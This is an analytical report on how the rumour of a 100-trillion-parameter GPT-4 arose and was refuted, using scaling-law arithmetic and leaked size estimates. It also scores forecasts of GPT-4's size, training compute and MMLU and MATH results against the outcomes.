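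On 24 August 2021 the chip company Cerebras presented a system that it said could handle neural networks of up to 120 trillion parameters, nearly 700 times the size of GPT-3. Lie (2021), in *Announcing the Cerebras Architecture for Extreme-Scale AI*, noted that the human brain has about that many synapses. Cerebras needed customers who wanted to train enormous models, and OpenAI was a possible one. That month Andrew Feldman, Cerebras's chief executive, told Wired, "From talking to OpenAI, GPT-4 will be about 100 trillion parameters." He added that it would not be ready for several years.

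Feldman was passing on a conversation about a model that did not exist yet. His figure fell just within the capacity of the machine he was selling, but that doesn't show he made it up. Romero, the blogger who spread the remark, later wondered whether Feldman had been thinking of a successor to GPT-4, even though Feldman had said "GPT-4".

In September 2021 Romero published *GPT-4 Will Have 100 Trillion Parameters—500x the Size of GPT-3*, dropping the "about" from Feldman's figure. Wired was the only other source for the claim at the time. Romero's article drew about 100,000 views, mostly through Google searches.

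The rumoured figure implied a larger proportional increase than any OpenAI had made between earlier GPT models. The first GPT had 117 million parameters, GPT-2 had 13 times as many, and GPT-3 had 117 times as many as GPT-2. Another 117-fold increase would have given GPT-4 about 20 trillion parameters, a fifth of the rumoured number.

### Altman's denials

Altman denied the figure almost at once, but at an event he wanted to keep off the record. In September 2021 he answered questions at an online meetup of about 250 people, most of them from LessWrong. Nobody recorded it, and one attendee's written summary was taken down at Altman's request, but The Decoder's *OpenAI: First insights into GPT-4 and the possible AI future* reported the contents. According to that report, Altman said that OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters with GPT-4, and that a model of that size was a long way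 off. He said GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than GPT-3 but would need significantly more computing power. He expected most of the progress to come from better data, better algorithms and more precise fine-tuning.

Unlike the rumour, the denial was only partly public. Romero did not publish a correction until April 2022. It has since had about 200,000 views, twice as many as the original article, to which he also added a warning. But by then other people were repeating the number without linking to him, so the people who needed the correction were no longer his readers.

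The rumour reached its largest audience after ChatGPT made the subject popular. It usually appeared as a picture of a small circle for GPT-3 beside a huge one for GPT-4. If the circles' areas were proportional to the parameter counts, the larger would be 24 times as wide as the smaller. Two such pictures had 5 million views between them on Twitter. A post of 11 January 2023, which The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* reproduced, said GPT-4 would make ChatGPT "look like a toy" and gave the two parameter counts as the reason.

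An interviewer from the venture capital newsletter StrictlyVC asked Altman about the picture that month. Futurism reports that he called the claim "complete bullshit" and the rumour mill "a ridiculous thing". On 20 January Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, posted a parody of the picture.

Altman's other famous line from the interview, that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be", was a prediction about the public's mood. He explained that people seemed to expect an artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human abilities, and that OpenAI didn't have one. Neither this remark nor his denial of the rumoured number indicated how large GPT-4 was.

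Some reports of the denial muddled the claim. The Hindu described the picture as a comparison of how much data the two models had learned from. The Decoder's summary put the rumoured figure at 10 trillion parameters, but a post reproduced below it gave 100 trillion.

Futurism also suggested that Altman might be shrewdly playing down expectations. As a chief executive with a product to launch, he had a reason to do so. But he had rejected the same number sixteen months earlier, when the launch was still far off, so that can't be the whole explanation.

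### What a model of that size would have needed

Anyone could have tested the rumour with the approximation C ≈ 6 × N × D. Suppose OpenAI had trained a dense model with 100 trillion parameters on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3:

6 × 10¹⁴ × 3 × 10¹¹ = 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is over 570 times GPT-3's training compute and about nine times 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Metaculus later used to resolve a question on GPT-4's compute. *GPT-4 Predictions* describes a cluster of 10,000 A100 chips, which would take about three and a half years to train such a model. Feldman's full remark, which included "several years", was therefore at least arithmetically possible. The January posts claimed that a model of this size was about to launch, which would have required OpenAI to own far more chips than anyone supposed.

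And GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are very little text for so large a network. By 2022 the usual advice was to train on about 20 tokens for every parameter. For this model that means 2,000 trillion tokens, and the compute becomes

6 × 10¹⁴ × 2 × 10¹⁵ = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

The same cluster would need about 24,000 years. *GPT-4 Predictions* also cites an estimate that the world has about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, only 0.5% of the amount required for training.

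However, N counts only active parameters, so this check rules out a dense model of 100 trillion parameters but not a sparse one, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters at a time.

### Why size stopped standing for ability

The advice about 20 tokens per parameter comes from research that DeepMind published in 2022. Two years earlier, OpenAI's researchers had measured how a model's loss falls as its size, training text and compute increase. They concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on size. With ten times the compute, developers should use about five times as many parameters but only twice as much text. OpenAI's advice helped to produce a generation of very large models, and it made the parameter count look like the most important number.

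DeepMind's researchers found instead that parameters and training text should grow in equal proportion, so with ten times the compute, each should be about 3.2 times as large. They had already trained Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which has only 70 billion parameters, on roughly 1.5 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%. Its training used about 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3.

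The researchers also fitted a formula for the loss L, which *GPT-4 Predictions* used for its own forecast:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the minimum loss for any model, regardless of its size or the amount of text it is trained on. The second is the loss added by having a finite number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on a finite amount of text. For GPT-3, the second term is 0.06 and the third is 0.25, for a total loss of about 2.00. Most of GPT-3's reducible loss therefore came from its limited training text.

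By this formula, a model with the rumoured 100 trillion parameters, trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, would have a loss of about 1.95. Chinchilla's is slightly better, at about 1.93, and its training used less than a three-hundredth of the compute. Even a model with infinitely many parameters would only get down to 1.94 on that amount of text. The formula comes from models thousands of times smaller, so the second decimal place is unreliable at 100 trillion. But it does explain why readers could learn so little about GPT-4's abilities from the picture with the two circles. They also needed to know how much text the model would learn from, which the posts left out.

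### The 100-trillion-parameter model of 2022

By the time the picture went viral, somebody had already trained a model with 100 trillion parameters. Barnett (2020) posted the question *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* on Metaculus in February 2020, before GPT-3 came out. Metaculus resolved it as "yes" on 28 March 2022, nearly a year before GPT-4's release. The community's forecast, from 203 people, stood at 90%.

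No leap in ability followed, and most of the people who shared the picture ten months later had presumably never heard of the model. The question accepted any deep learning model, including sparse ones, so a developer could satisfy it with little compute. For example, a network could have 10,000 parts with 10 billion parameters each and send every token to just one part. It would have 100 trillion parameters in total but only 10 billion active for any token. Training it on 300 billion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²² FLOP, about a seventeenth of what GPT-3 needed.

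Metaculus has a separate question on whether anyone would train a *dense* model of 100 trillion parameters before 2026, and forecasters there gave it a 15% chance. A dense model large enough to settle Barnett's 2020 question would also have settled this one, so the model that settled Barnett's was almost certainly sparse.

The rumour of a 100-trillion-parameter GPT-4 left open whether the network would be dense or sparse, so OpenAI could in principle have made it true with a sparse network that was no more capable than GPT-3.

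### What careful forecasters expected

The largest crowd to forecast GPT-4's size was the 110 people who answered an undated Metaculus question. Their median was 3.6 trillion parameters, about 20 times GPT-3's size, with quartiles at 1.4 and 8.9 trillion. They gave a 2.4% chance that GPT-4 would exceed 50 trillion parameters, so they gave the 100-trillion rumour at most that chance. They gave a 2.3% chance that GPT-4 would be smaller than GPT-3.

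Most of the forecasts were probably made before the leaks of mid-2023, though some could have come after the release in March. If many forecasters had updated their forecasts after the leaks, the median should have moved towards the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion and the quartiles should have narrowed around it, as they did on RyanBeck's question. Instead, the median is twice that figure and the quartiles are still far apart.

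*GPT-4 Predictions* derived a much lower figure from its median compute forecast of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepMind's researchers had used three methods to calculate the best model size for a given amount of compute, and the post averaged the results. By those averages, a model with 175 billion parameters should be trained with 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and one with 280 billion with 1.9 × 10²⁵. The forecast for GPT-4 fell between the two, and the post's best guess was 200 billion parameters. Its later calculations used 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which would make GPT-4 the same size as GPT-3 but trained on 13 times as much text.

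Altman's remarks at the 2021 meetup supported this. The post cites his statement that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, and explains that this made sense because GPT-3 had too many parameters for the amount of text it was trained on. The reasoning is good, and the post states each assumption openly. The assumption that GPT-4 would be dense like the earlier GPT models turned out to matter a great deal.

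### The evidence on GPT-4's actual size

OpenAI's staff have said on the record only that GPT-4's size helped. In Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, Jakub Pachocki, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, says that the model's increased size and larger training set seemed to be part of the reason for its better accuracy. Every published figure for its size comes from outsiders or from people who do not speak for OpenAI.

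The first prominent estimate appeared ten days after the release. Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (2023) states in one sentence that GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters. Semafor doesn't attribute the figure to anyone, though it may have come from one of the article's eight sources, who knew the story of Musk's break with OpenAI. The round number could also be shorthand for "more than a trillion".

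In June 2023 George Hotz, a programmer who founded a self-driving company, said that GPT-4 was a "mixture of experts", a kind of sparse network in which a small component chooses which of several sub-networks, the experts, will process each token. He said GPT-4 had eight experts with 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023) quotes a reply from Soumith Chintala, a founder of the widely used AI software PyTorch, who said he "might have heard the same" and guessed that people were passing such information around. His reply gives Hotz's claim some support, but it isn't independent confirmation if both men had heard the same gossip.

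On 10 July, Patel and Wong (2023) published more detail in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, an article for paying subscribers of the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Its contents soon leaked. According to The Decoder's summary, they said that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters in total, with 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, that it used two experts for each token, and that it had trained on about 13 trillion tokens.

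The two accounts agree on the total but not the design. Two experts of 111 billion parameters each total 222 billion, very close to the size Hotz gave for a single expert. One account may well be a garbled copy of the other, or both may come from the same conversation, so their agreement on the total is weaker evidence than it looks.

The leaked figures do fit together. With two experts active,

6 × 222 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP

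which is about a fifth below the 2.1 × 10²⁵ that Metaculus accepted. The parts of the network outside the experts work on every token and would make up some of the difference. Unfortunately Metaculus settled its question in October 2023, three months after the leak, and whoever chose the figure may have relied on the leaked numbers. In that case the match tells us nothing new.

A LessWrong thread on Semafor's report, *GPT 4 specs 1 trillion parameters*, offers a partial check. One commenter used Epoch AI's compute estimate and DeepMind's result to estimate about 400 billion parameters, with a range from 100 billion to 1 trillion. A dense model of 400 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The commenter therefore seems to have started from nearly the same amount of compute and reached a quarter of the leaked size by assuming that every parameter was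 active, but the total size of a sparse model can't be calculated from compute alone.

Patel and Wong also argue from the speed and price of GPT-4's answers, which anyone could observe. A dense model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each token. If each parameter takes two bytes, a trillion-parameter model reads 2 trillion bytes per token. At 33 tokens a second, their figure for keeping up with very fast readers, it would have to read about 67 trillion bytes every second. They calculate that even a server with eight H100s, Nvidia's newest chips at the time, could not do this. Yet OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips, for $0.06 per thousand tokens. If GPT-4 has more than a trillion parameters, it must therefore be sparse. The argument doesn't show that it has that many, because a much smaller dense model would also be fast enough.

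Cerebras, whose chief executive had once given a figure of 100 trillion parameters, later implied a much lower one. The Decoder's *Cerebras WSE 3 enables AI models to be ten times larger* reports the company's claim that its new computer could train models ten times larger than GPT-4, with up to 24 trillion parameters. That would put GPT-4 at about 2.4 trillion, though the company's numbers are rounded and come from its marketing.

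The best-supported estimate of GPT-4's total size is 1.8 trillion parameters, and this report uses that figure below. Semafor's figure was 1 trillion. Any estimate of active parameters is less certain than the total because it depends on details on which Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree.

### The surprise in powers of ten

The signed surprise is easiest to read here as a power of ten:

signed surprise = log₁₀(outcome / baseline)

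A value of +1 means GPT-4 was ten times as large as the baseline, −1 means a tenth as large, and −0.3 means half as large.

| Baseline | Expected parameters | If GPT-4 has 1 trillion | If it has 1.8 trillion | If only about 220 billion active ones count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rumour | 100 trillion | −2.0 | −1.7 | −2.7 |
| Metaculus median, undated | 3.6 trillion | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| *GPT-4 Predictions* | 175 to 200 billion | +0.7 to +0.8 | +1.0 | 0.0 to +0.1 |

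The rumoured figure of 100 trillion parameters was far too high. It is about 56 times the estimate of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, and more than 40 times any credible estimate.

The Metaculus crowd's forecast was good for a quantity that nobody outside OpenAI could look up, if it dates from before the release. An outcome of 1.8 trillion parameters falls at about the 30th percentile of the forecast, which is an ordinary result. One trillion would fall near the 17th, which is low but not alarming.

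*GPT-4 Predictions* underestimated the model's size by a factor of ten, whereas the rumour overestimated it. A better estimate of compute would not have been enough to correct the forecast, because at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP the post's averages from DeepMind's work give a model of around 300 billion parameters, only a sixth of 1.8 trillion. Most of the error came from assuming that GPT-4 would be dense. If the leaked design is right, the forecast was close to perfect for active parameters, but the post doesn't distinguish these from the total, so its author can hardly claim credit for the match.

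Altman's statement in 2021 had the same ambiguity. If "not much larger than GPT-3" referred to active parameters, he was right, with an estimated 222 billion for GPT-4 against 175 billion for GPT-3. If it referred to the total, he was wrong by a factor of ten, perhaps because OpenAI changed its plans over the following year. According to the report of the meetup, he also said that GPT-4 would handle only text, but the finished model accepts images, so plans may have changed on more than one point. Either way, his statement misled the people who took it most seriously, since a guess that GPT-4 would be ten times the size of GPT-3 would have been almost exactly right.

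One LessWrong commenter went further, arguing from the 2021 statement that OpenAI could easily afford a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, so if it was not building one, larger models had probably stopped giving much better results. Others objected that Altman had also promised much more compute, which was just as consistent with scaling still working. If the leaks are right, OpenAI was about to build a model of almost exactly the size the commenter thought it had decided against.

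People tend to forget how much the forecasts differed. In the thread on *GPT 4 specs 1 trillion parameters*, another commenter responded to Semafor's figure by saying that six times GPT-3's size was about what "most of us were expecting". That may have been true of the people he knew, but the recorded forecasts were 20 times GPT-3's size on Metaculus and about the same size as GPT-3 in *GPT-4 Predictions*, with six times falling between them.

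### Compute, where the careful forecasts were too low

Comparisons based on GPT-4's training compute are more consistent than those based on its size. The table compares each baseline with the unconfirmed figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Baseline | Expected compute (FLOP) | Signed surprise |
|---|---|---|
| The rumour, if dense and with GPT-3's amount of text | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | −0.9 |
| Tamay's question, final median | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | +0.2 |
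| *GPT-4 Predictions* | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | +0.6 |
| Barnett's 2022 question, final median | 3.9 × 10²⁴ | +0.7 |

All three careful forecasts were below the estimate, by factors of about 1.6, 3.7 and 5.4. The gap on Tamay's question is the hardest to interpret because its forecasters had months to adjust to the leaks. Their forecast from before the release may have been further off.

Metaculus had settled the other question long before Barnett's closed, at a value more than five times the final median on Barnett's. Presumably few of his question's 24 forecasters came back to update, so that median may reflect what they thought around the time of the release. It is also close to the figure in *GPT-4 Predictions*. Still, the final medians of the two Metaculus questions differ by a factor of more than three for the same quantity, so quoting only one hides that disagreement.

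The forecast in *GPT-4 Predictions* has a known date and a full distribution, so its error is the most informative. If its curve has the usual log-normal shape (the logarithm of compute follows a bell curve), the outcome falls at about the 95th percentile. The individual assumptions were less wrong than that suggests. With 15,000 chips, the top of the post's range, OpenAI could have done 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in a little over three months, well within the one to six months the post allowed. In the comments, one reader pointed out that Microsoft had built OpenAI a machine with 10,000 processors in 2020, so a number above 15,000 was possible, if unlikely. Another had heard that the cluster had grown a great deal since then.

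The post also underestimated the amount of training text, allowing for 4 trillion tokens. The leaked figure is 13 trillion, which is more than one widely cited estimate of all the high-quality text in the world. OpenAI may have repeated some of its text, or used text that the estimate did not count as high-quality.

GPT-4 used about 67 times as much compute as GPT-3, which was more than the people who did the arithmetic had expected. *GPT-4 Predictions* had forecast an increase of about 20 times, after one of 200 times from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and concluded that GPT-4 was unlikely to improve on GPT-3 the way GPT-3 had improved on GPT-2. The people who shared the two circles had expected far too much growth in parameters. Altman had told the meetup in 2021 that compute would grow significantly and parameters would not, but he gave no number for either.

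## Test scores: GPT-4 against the benchmark forecasts

Careful forecasters underestimated GPT-4's training compute, and they also guessed too low on MMLU, by 3 to 14 percentage points. But most of the test-score forecasts were about the best score any AI system would reach by a fixed date. GPT-4's 86.4% settled the MMLU question for 2023 because it was still the record on that date.

### The first round, in 2022

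Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, set up the forecasts in August 2021. His research group picked four benchmarks: MMLU, MATH, a video recognition test, and a test of how accurately image classifiers label pictures deliberately altered to cause errors. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score on each benchmark as of 30 June each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

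The forecasters' central estimate for the record MMLU score in June 2022 was 57.1%, and the actual record was 67.5%. On MATH, they expected 12.7% and the record was 50.3%. They had thought any MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely, according to Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI.

Hardly anyone had expected higher scores on MATH. The best score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had written that accuracy was rising so slowly with model size that real progress would need better algorithms. The computer science students they tested scored between 40% and 90%. Steinhardt was startled that the Hypermind forecasters expected 52% by 2025, and he wasn't sure his own range would have reached even 50%. Google's Minerva, a language model trained further on mathematical text, passed 50% in 2022, three years earlier than the forecasters expected.

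The forecasts missed partly because Hypermind's interface limited how wide they could be. Eli Lifland, one of the participants, gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval for MMLU would have contained the result without the limit. He did not think removing the limit would have fixed his MATH forecast. Steinhardt had also paid a separate forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores for 2026 with software that had no such limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

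The size of the MATH miss also depended on a coincidence. Google published Minerva's results on 30 June 2022, the day the question resolved. If Google had published a day later, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have been 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low, even though the technology would have been the same. Forecasting a record on a given date means forecasting when companies will publish, as well as what their systems can do.

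The other two benchmarks moved less dramatically. Video recognition did somewhat better than forecast and the image test somewhat worse.

### The forecasts for June 2023

Metaculus cited the 2022 miss as its reason for asking again in *MMLU SOTA in 2023-2025* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"). The question was set to resolve exactly as Hypermind's does. It opened on 4 July 2022 and had drawn 47 forecasters by the time it closed three years later, according to its full listing, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). The crowd was presumably much smaller on 17 July 2022, the date of the Metaculus forecast that Steinhardt later used for comparison.

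Steinhardt registered his own forecasts the same day. He explained them in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, after a one-hour exercise with his research group. The record on MMLU belonged to DeepMind's Chinchilla, but Minerva was much better at the 19 of the 57 subjects that cover science and mathematics, with about 75% against Chinchilla's 54.9%. A model as good as the better of the two in every subject would score

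67.5 + (75 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

He gave a 65% chance that somebody would build a model with both sets of strengths. He then made two estimates, both starting from 74.2%. The first added about 5 points for the specific improvements he could think of, giving 79.2%. The second used the historical trend, in which scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month. At three quarters of that speed, they would rise 10.8 points in a year, to 85%. He settled on a median of about 83%.

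He also allowed for a year without a new record-setting language model. By his count, developers had published six since the start of 2019, or 1.7 a year. If they arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%, and in that case the record would probably stay below 74.2%.

The Metaculus median for MMLU was also about 83%, according to a commenter writing after GPT-4's release. That figure fits Steinhardt's remark that the crowd's forecast was very similar to his own, though slightly higher. The Hypermind median in mid-July was only 72.5%.

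| Forecast, July 2022 | MMLU median | Signed surprise (result 86.4%) | MATH median | Signed surprise (result 69.6%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 72.5% | +13.9 | 64.1% | +5.5 |
| Metaculus | about 83% | +3.4 | 74% | −4.4 |
| Steinhardt | about 83% | about +3 | about 73% | about −3 |

The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution and the MATH result at the 41st, both ordinary outcomes. Planned Obsolescence concluded in 2023 that language models had surprised most experts in both 2022 and 2023, though it acknowledged that their benchmark forecasts had improved. On these two tests, the big surprise came in June 2022, before GPT-4 had finished training. People who revised their forecasts within weeks of that miss were not far wrong about the following year.

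Hypermind's forecasters had the same information and did much worse on MMLU. Steinhardt pointed out at the time that their median was lower than the 74.2% achievable by combining two existing models. They had until 14 August to respond to his argument, but the result still fell far outside their final distribution. One participant thought the traders there were less informed, and suspected that a display of current scores had pulled their guesses down. Another reader asked whether the forecast still included entries from 2021 that nobody had updated. If it did, Hypermind's figure was partly a year old, and comparing it with the Metaculus forecast would be unfair.

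Hypermind's median was already too low before GPT-4 came out, because a fine-tuned version of Google's PaLM had scored 75.2%. The Metaculus forecast depended on a release like GPT-4. On 13 March 2023, the record was still almost 8 points below the Metaculus median, with three and a half months to go. If OpenAI had taken the extra six months it considered, and nobody else had beaten PaLM by the end of June, Metaculus would have been almost 8 points too high and Hypermind less than 3 points too low. Forecasters on Metaculus deserve credit for expecting that some company would release a much better model within the year, but they were right partly because OpenAI's management decided not to wait.

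### MATH and the rules of the question

The MATH record of 69.6% came from a version of GPT-4 that Hunter Lightman's team at OpenAI had fine-tuned on mathematical text and taught to write its solutions in separate steps. The score therefore doesn't measure the model released to the public in March.

Steinhardt estimated where the improvement over Minerva had come from. He attributed about 11 points to GPT-4 itself, because it was bigger, had more training data and struck a better balance between the two, and another 8 to the step-by-step training. He subtracted one point because the team had used less mathematical text than Google. He said these figures were guesses. He also noticed that in his forecast a year earlier, he had assumed that models would get bigger but forgotten that their developers would also train them on more text.

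Steinhardt's trend estimates for MATH and MMLU, adjusted for slowing progress, were closer to the results than his final medians. MATH scores had been rising by 2.9 points a month, which would have taken the record to 85.1% by June 2023, far above the actual result. On other benchmarks, early bursts of progress had usually slowed, so Steinhardt guessed that MATH scores would rise at 60% of their former rate. This gave 71%, within 1.5 points of the result. His slowed-down trend for MMLU, at 85%, was just as close. He used judgement to decide how much to slow each trend, so these results don't establish a general method.

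The minus sign for MATH in the table is less certain than the plus sign for MMLU. Lightman's team had also found a way to pick the best of many attempted solutions, which raised the score by about 10 points. Steinhardt excluded that result because the method used training data that the question did not allow. Including it would have put the record at around 80%, several points above the Metaculus median but below the upper quartile of 83%. A similar argument followed in August 2023, when a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own programs reached 84.3%. Some readers thought this should count in future rounds. Others replied that the contests the problems come from forbid calculators, and that a program can solve many of the problems by trying every possible answer.

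### Experts and superforecasters

A larger group of 169 people made forecasts at about the same time, in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Some were specialists in areas such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record. They argued with each other and then gave probabilities. Their long-term forecasts got most of the attention. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion changed neither group's views much on the large threats to humanity.

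The tournament also asked about MMLU and MATH, but for 2024 and 2030. Its forecasts can't be compared directly with GPT-4's score, since other developers had another year to improve on that score. For an early indication, Steinhardt used the latest Metaculus forecast for 2024 in August 2023 as a stand-in for the result. He estimated about a 50% chance that the MMLU record would pass the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would pass the AI experts'.

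The answers came in September 2025, when the tournament's organisers published Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). A companion article, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

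| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the test scores, these figures are most likely the chances of a result at least as high as the actual one. If so, the MMLU record was at about the 75th percentile of the experts' forecast and the 93rd of the superforecasters'. Both groups had expected a lower score, but the experts' miss is not unusual, and the result was just below the 95th percentile of the superforecasters' forecast, the level Steinhardt had worried about.

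The superforecasters had started even lower. Their first MATH forecast for 2024 had a 95th percentile of 55%, only a few points above Minerva's score that same summer. They seem not to have known about Minerva, whereas the AI experts did. Knowing the latest result evidently helped a lot on this question and may account for much of the experts' advantage. Across all 38 questions that the institute could score, including ones on energy and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups also failed to beat a simple algorithm that continued the existing trend.

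### From chips to a test score

These forecasters all predicted a record score. *GPT-4 Predictions*, by Stephen McAleese, instead tried to predict GPT-4's own score and showed each step.

His median compute estimate of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP led him to assume 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. (That combination would actually use only about 4.2 × 10²⁴.) He then put the two numbers into DeepMind's formula for the loss:

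1.69 + 0.061 + 0.122 = 1.873

Finally, he needed to convert a loss into a test score, and there was no established formula for doing so. He took five existing models, calculated each one's loss in the same way, and paired it with the model's MMLU score.

| Model | Calculated loss | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% |
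| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% |

The straight line that best fits these points is

MMLU ≈ 459.3 − 203.1 × loss

so a fall of 0.01 in the loss is worth about 2 points. For a loss of 1.873, the line gives 78.9%. McAleese noted that this would be a new record, nearly 4 points above the fine-tuned PaLM. GPT-4 beat his figure by 7.5 points.

The line is fitted to only five points, and not all of them lie close to it. GPT-3 and Gopher have almost the same calculated loss, but Gopher scores 16 points higher. McAleese gave no range for his MMLU forecast, but the standard method for a fitted line gives a rough one from this scatter, with a 50% chance of a score between about 73% and 85%. GPT-4's 86.4% falls at about the 79th percentile, so the forecast was low but respectable. Allowing for uncertainty in the loss itself would widen the range further.

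Most of the error seems to have come from the early steps of the forecast, where McAleese underestimated how much training OpenAI would do. With the leaked figures of 222 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, DeepMind's formula gives a loss of 1.834. McAleese's line for converting loss into test scores then gives 86.8%, almost exactly GPT-4's score, so the line itself was fine. The close match is partly luck. The leaks are unconfirmed, and DeepMind worked out its formula for dense models. Counting all 1.8 trillion parameters instead of only the active ones gives 93%.

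The line can't stay accurate at much higher scores, because it gives a score of 116% at a loss of 1.69, the minimum in DeepMind's formula. Somewhere below 100%, each further fall in the loss must start to add fewer points, which makes it hard to judge whether a miss of 7.5 points is large.

### How large was the miss?

A comment on McAleese's retrospective suggests that his original forecast was 78.9%, not 79.4%. The comment quotes an earlier version of the retrospective, which put his prediction at 179.7% of GPT-3's score. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, so the prediction would have been 78.9%.

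McAleese calculated that his prediction was 8.1% below the true score, and called this fairly accurate. One reader disagreed, arguing that when scores approach 100%, one should look at wrong answers. McAleese had expected GPT-4 to get about 20% of the questions wrong and it got 13.6% wrong, so he had predicted about 50% more errors than it made.

McAleese replied that he was measuring how far the result lay from his line, for which percentage error is the usual formula. He added that nobody could have known beforehand that the score would be so high, since GPT-3 had scored only 43.9%. He also said that two students who get 91% and 99% on a test both get an A. The reader answered that a 99% chance of surviving a commercial flight and a 99.99999% chance differ by about one percentage point, but at 99% there would be dozens of crashes an hour.

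The flight example is persuasive because each failure kills people. A mistake on MMLU does no harm by itself, so counting errors there needs a different justification. If a company wants to use a model for work that someone must check, the error rate determines how much checking is needed, and the reader's measure is the right one. McAleese's measure shows how far off his line was.

His argument from GPT-3's score is weaker. He predicted a gain of 35 points over that score, more than four fifths of the 42.5 points GPT-4 gained. But he knew when he wrote that the record stood at 75.2%. He predicted a gain of 3.7 points over that record, a third of the actual 11.2.

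Another commenter suggested log-odds. The odds of a right answer are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

On the log-odds scale, going from 50% to 60% is a step of 0.41, and going from 90% to 95% is a step of 0.75, although it is only half as many percentage points. The scale also removes the inconsistency behind the dispute. McAleese's error is 8% if one counts right answers and about 50% if one counts wrong ones, but in log-odds it is the same size either way, because swapping right and wrong only changes the sign.

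| MMLU forecast | Result | Points too low | Predicted errors ÷ actual errors | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind for 2023, 72.5% | 86.4% | 13.9 | 2.02 | 0.88 |
| McAleese, 78.9% | 86.4% | 7.5 | 1.55 | 0.53 |
| McAleese's retrospective, 79.4% | 86.4% | 7.0 | 1.51 | 0.50 |
| Metaculus for 2023, about 83% | 86.4% | 3.4 | 1.25 | 0.26 |
| Hypermind for 2022, 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 | 1.32 | 0.45 |

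All three measures necessarily rank the four forecasts of the same result in the same order, but they can disagree when comparing forecasts of different results. Hypermind's miss in 2022 was larger than McAleese's in 2023 in points but smaller in log-odds. The choice of measure could therefore determine whether forecasters seem to have been getting better or worse at predicting MMLU.

Outcome percentiles avoid this problem because changing the scale doesn't change how the possible results rank. If a forecaster put two thirds of the probability on scores below 86.4%, the same two thirds is on error rates above 13.6% and on log-odds below the corresponding value. Steinhardt's 66th percentile is therefore the 66th on any of these scales, as long as error rates are counted from highest to lowest. McAleese and his critic had to argue about scales because McAleese had published a single number.

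### What OpenAI had predicted

OpenAI did not have to solve the first half of McAleese's problem, because it knew how much compute it would use and had already fitted a loss curve to its smaller models.

The coding prediction was more ambitious, since it concerned something a user would notice. OpenAI's staff used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured how often each one wrote a program that passed the tests for a HumanEval problem. The raw pass rate was awkward to extrapolate, and on some single problems larger models occasionally did worse. The average of the logarithm behaved better:

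−average of log(pass rate) ≈ α × C^(−k)

Here C is the training compute, and α and k are positive constants that OpenAI fitted to the smaller models. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero, which corresponds to passing every time. The formula needs a pass rate above zero, so a problem that a small model never solves cannot be used to fit it. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems before sorting the others into the six groups whose pass rates it predicted. The forecast therefore tested whether a model would become more reliable at tasks that smaller ones could sometimes do, and did not cover the hardest tasks, where a surprise would have been most interesting.

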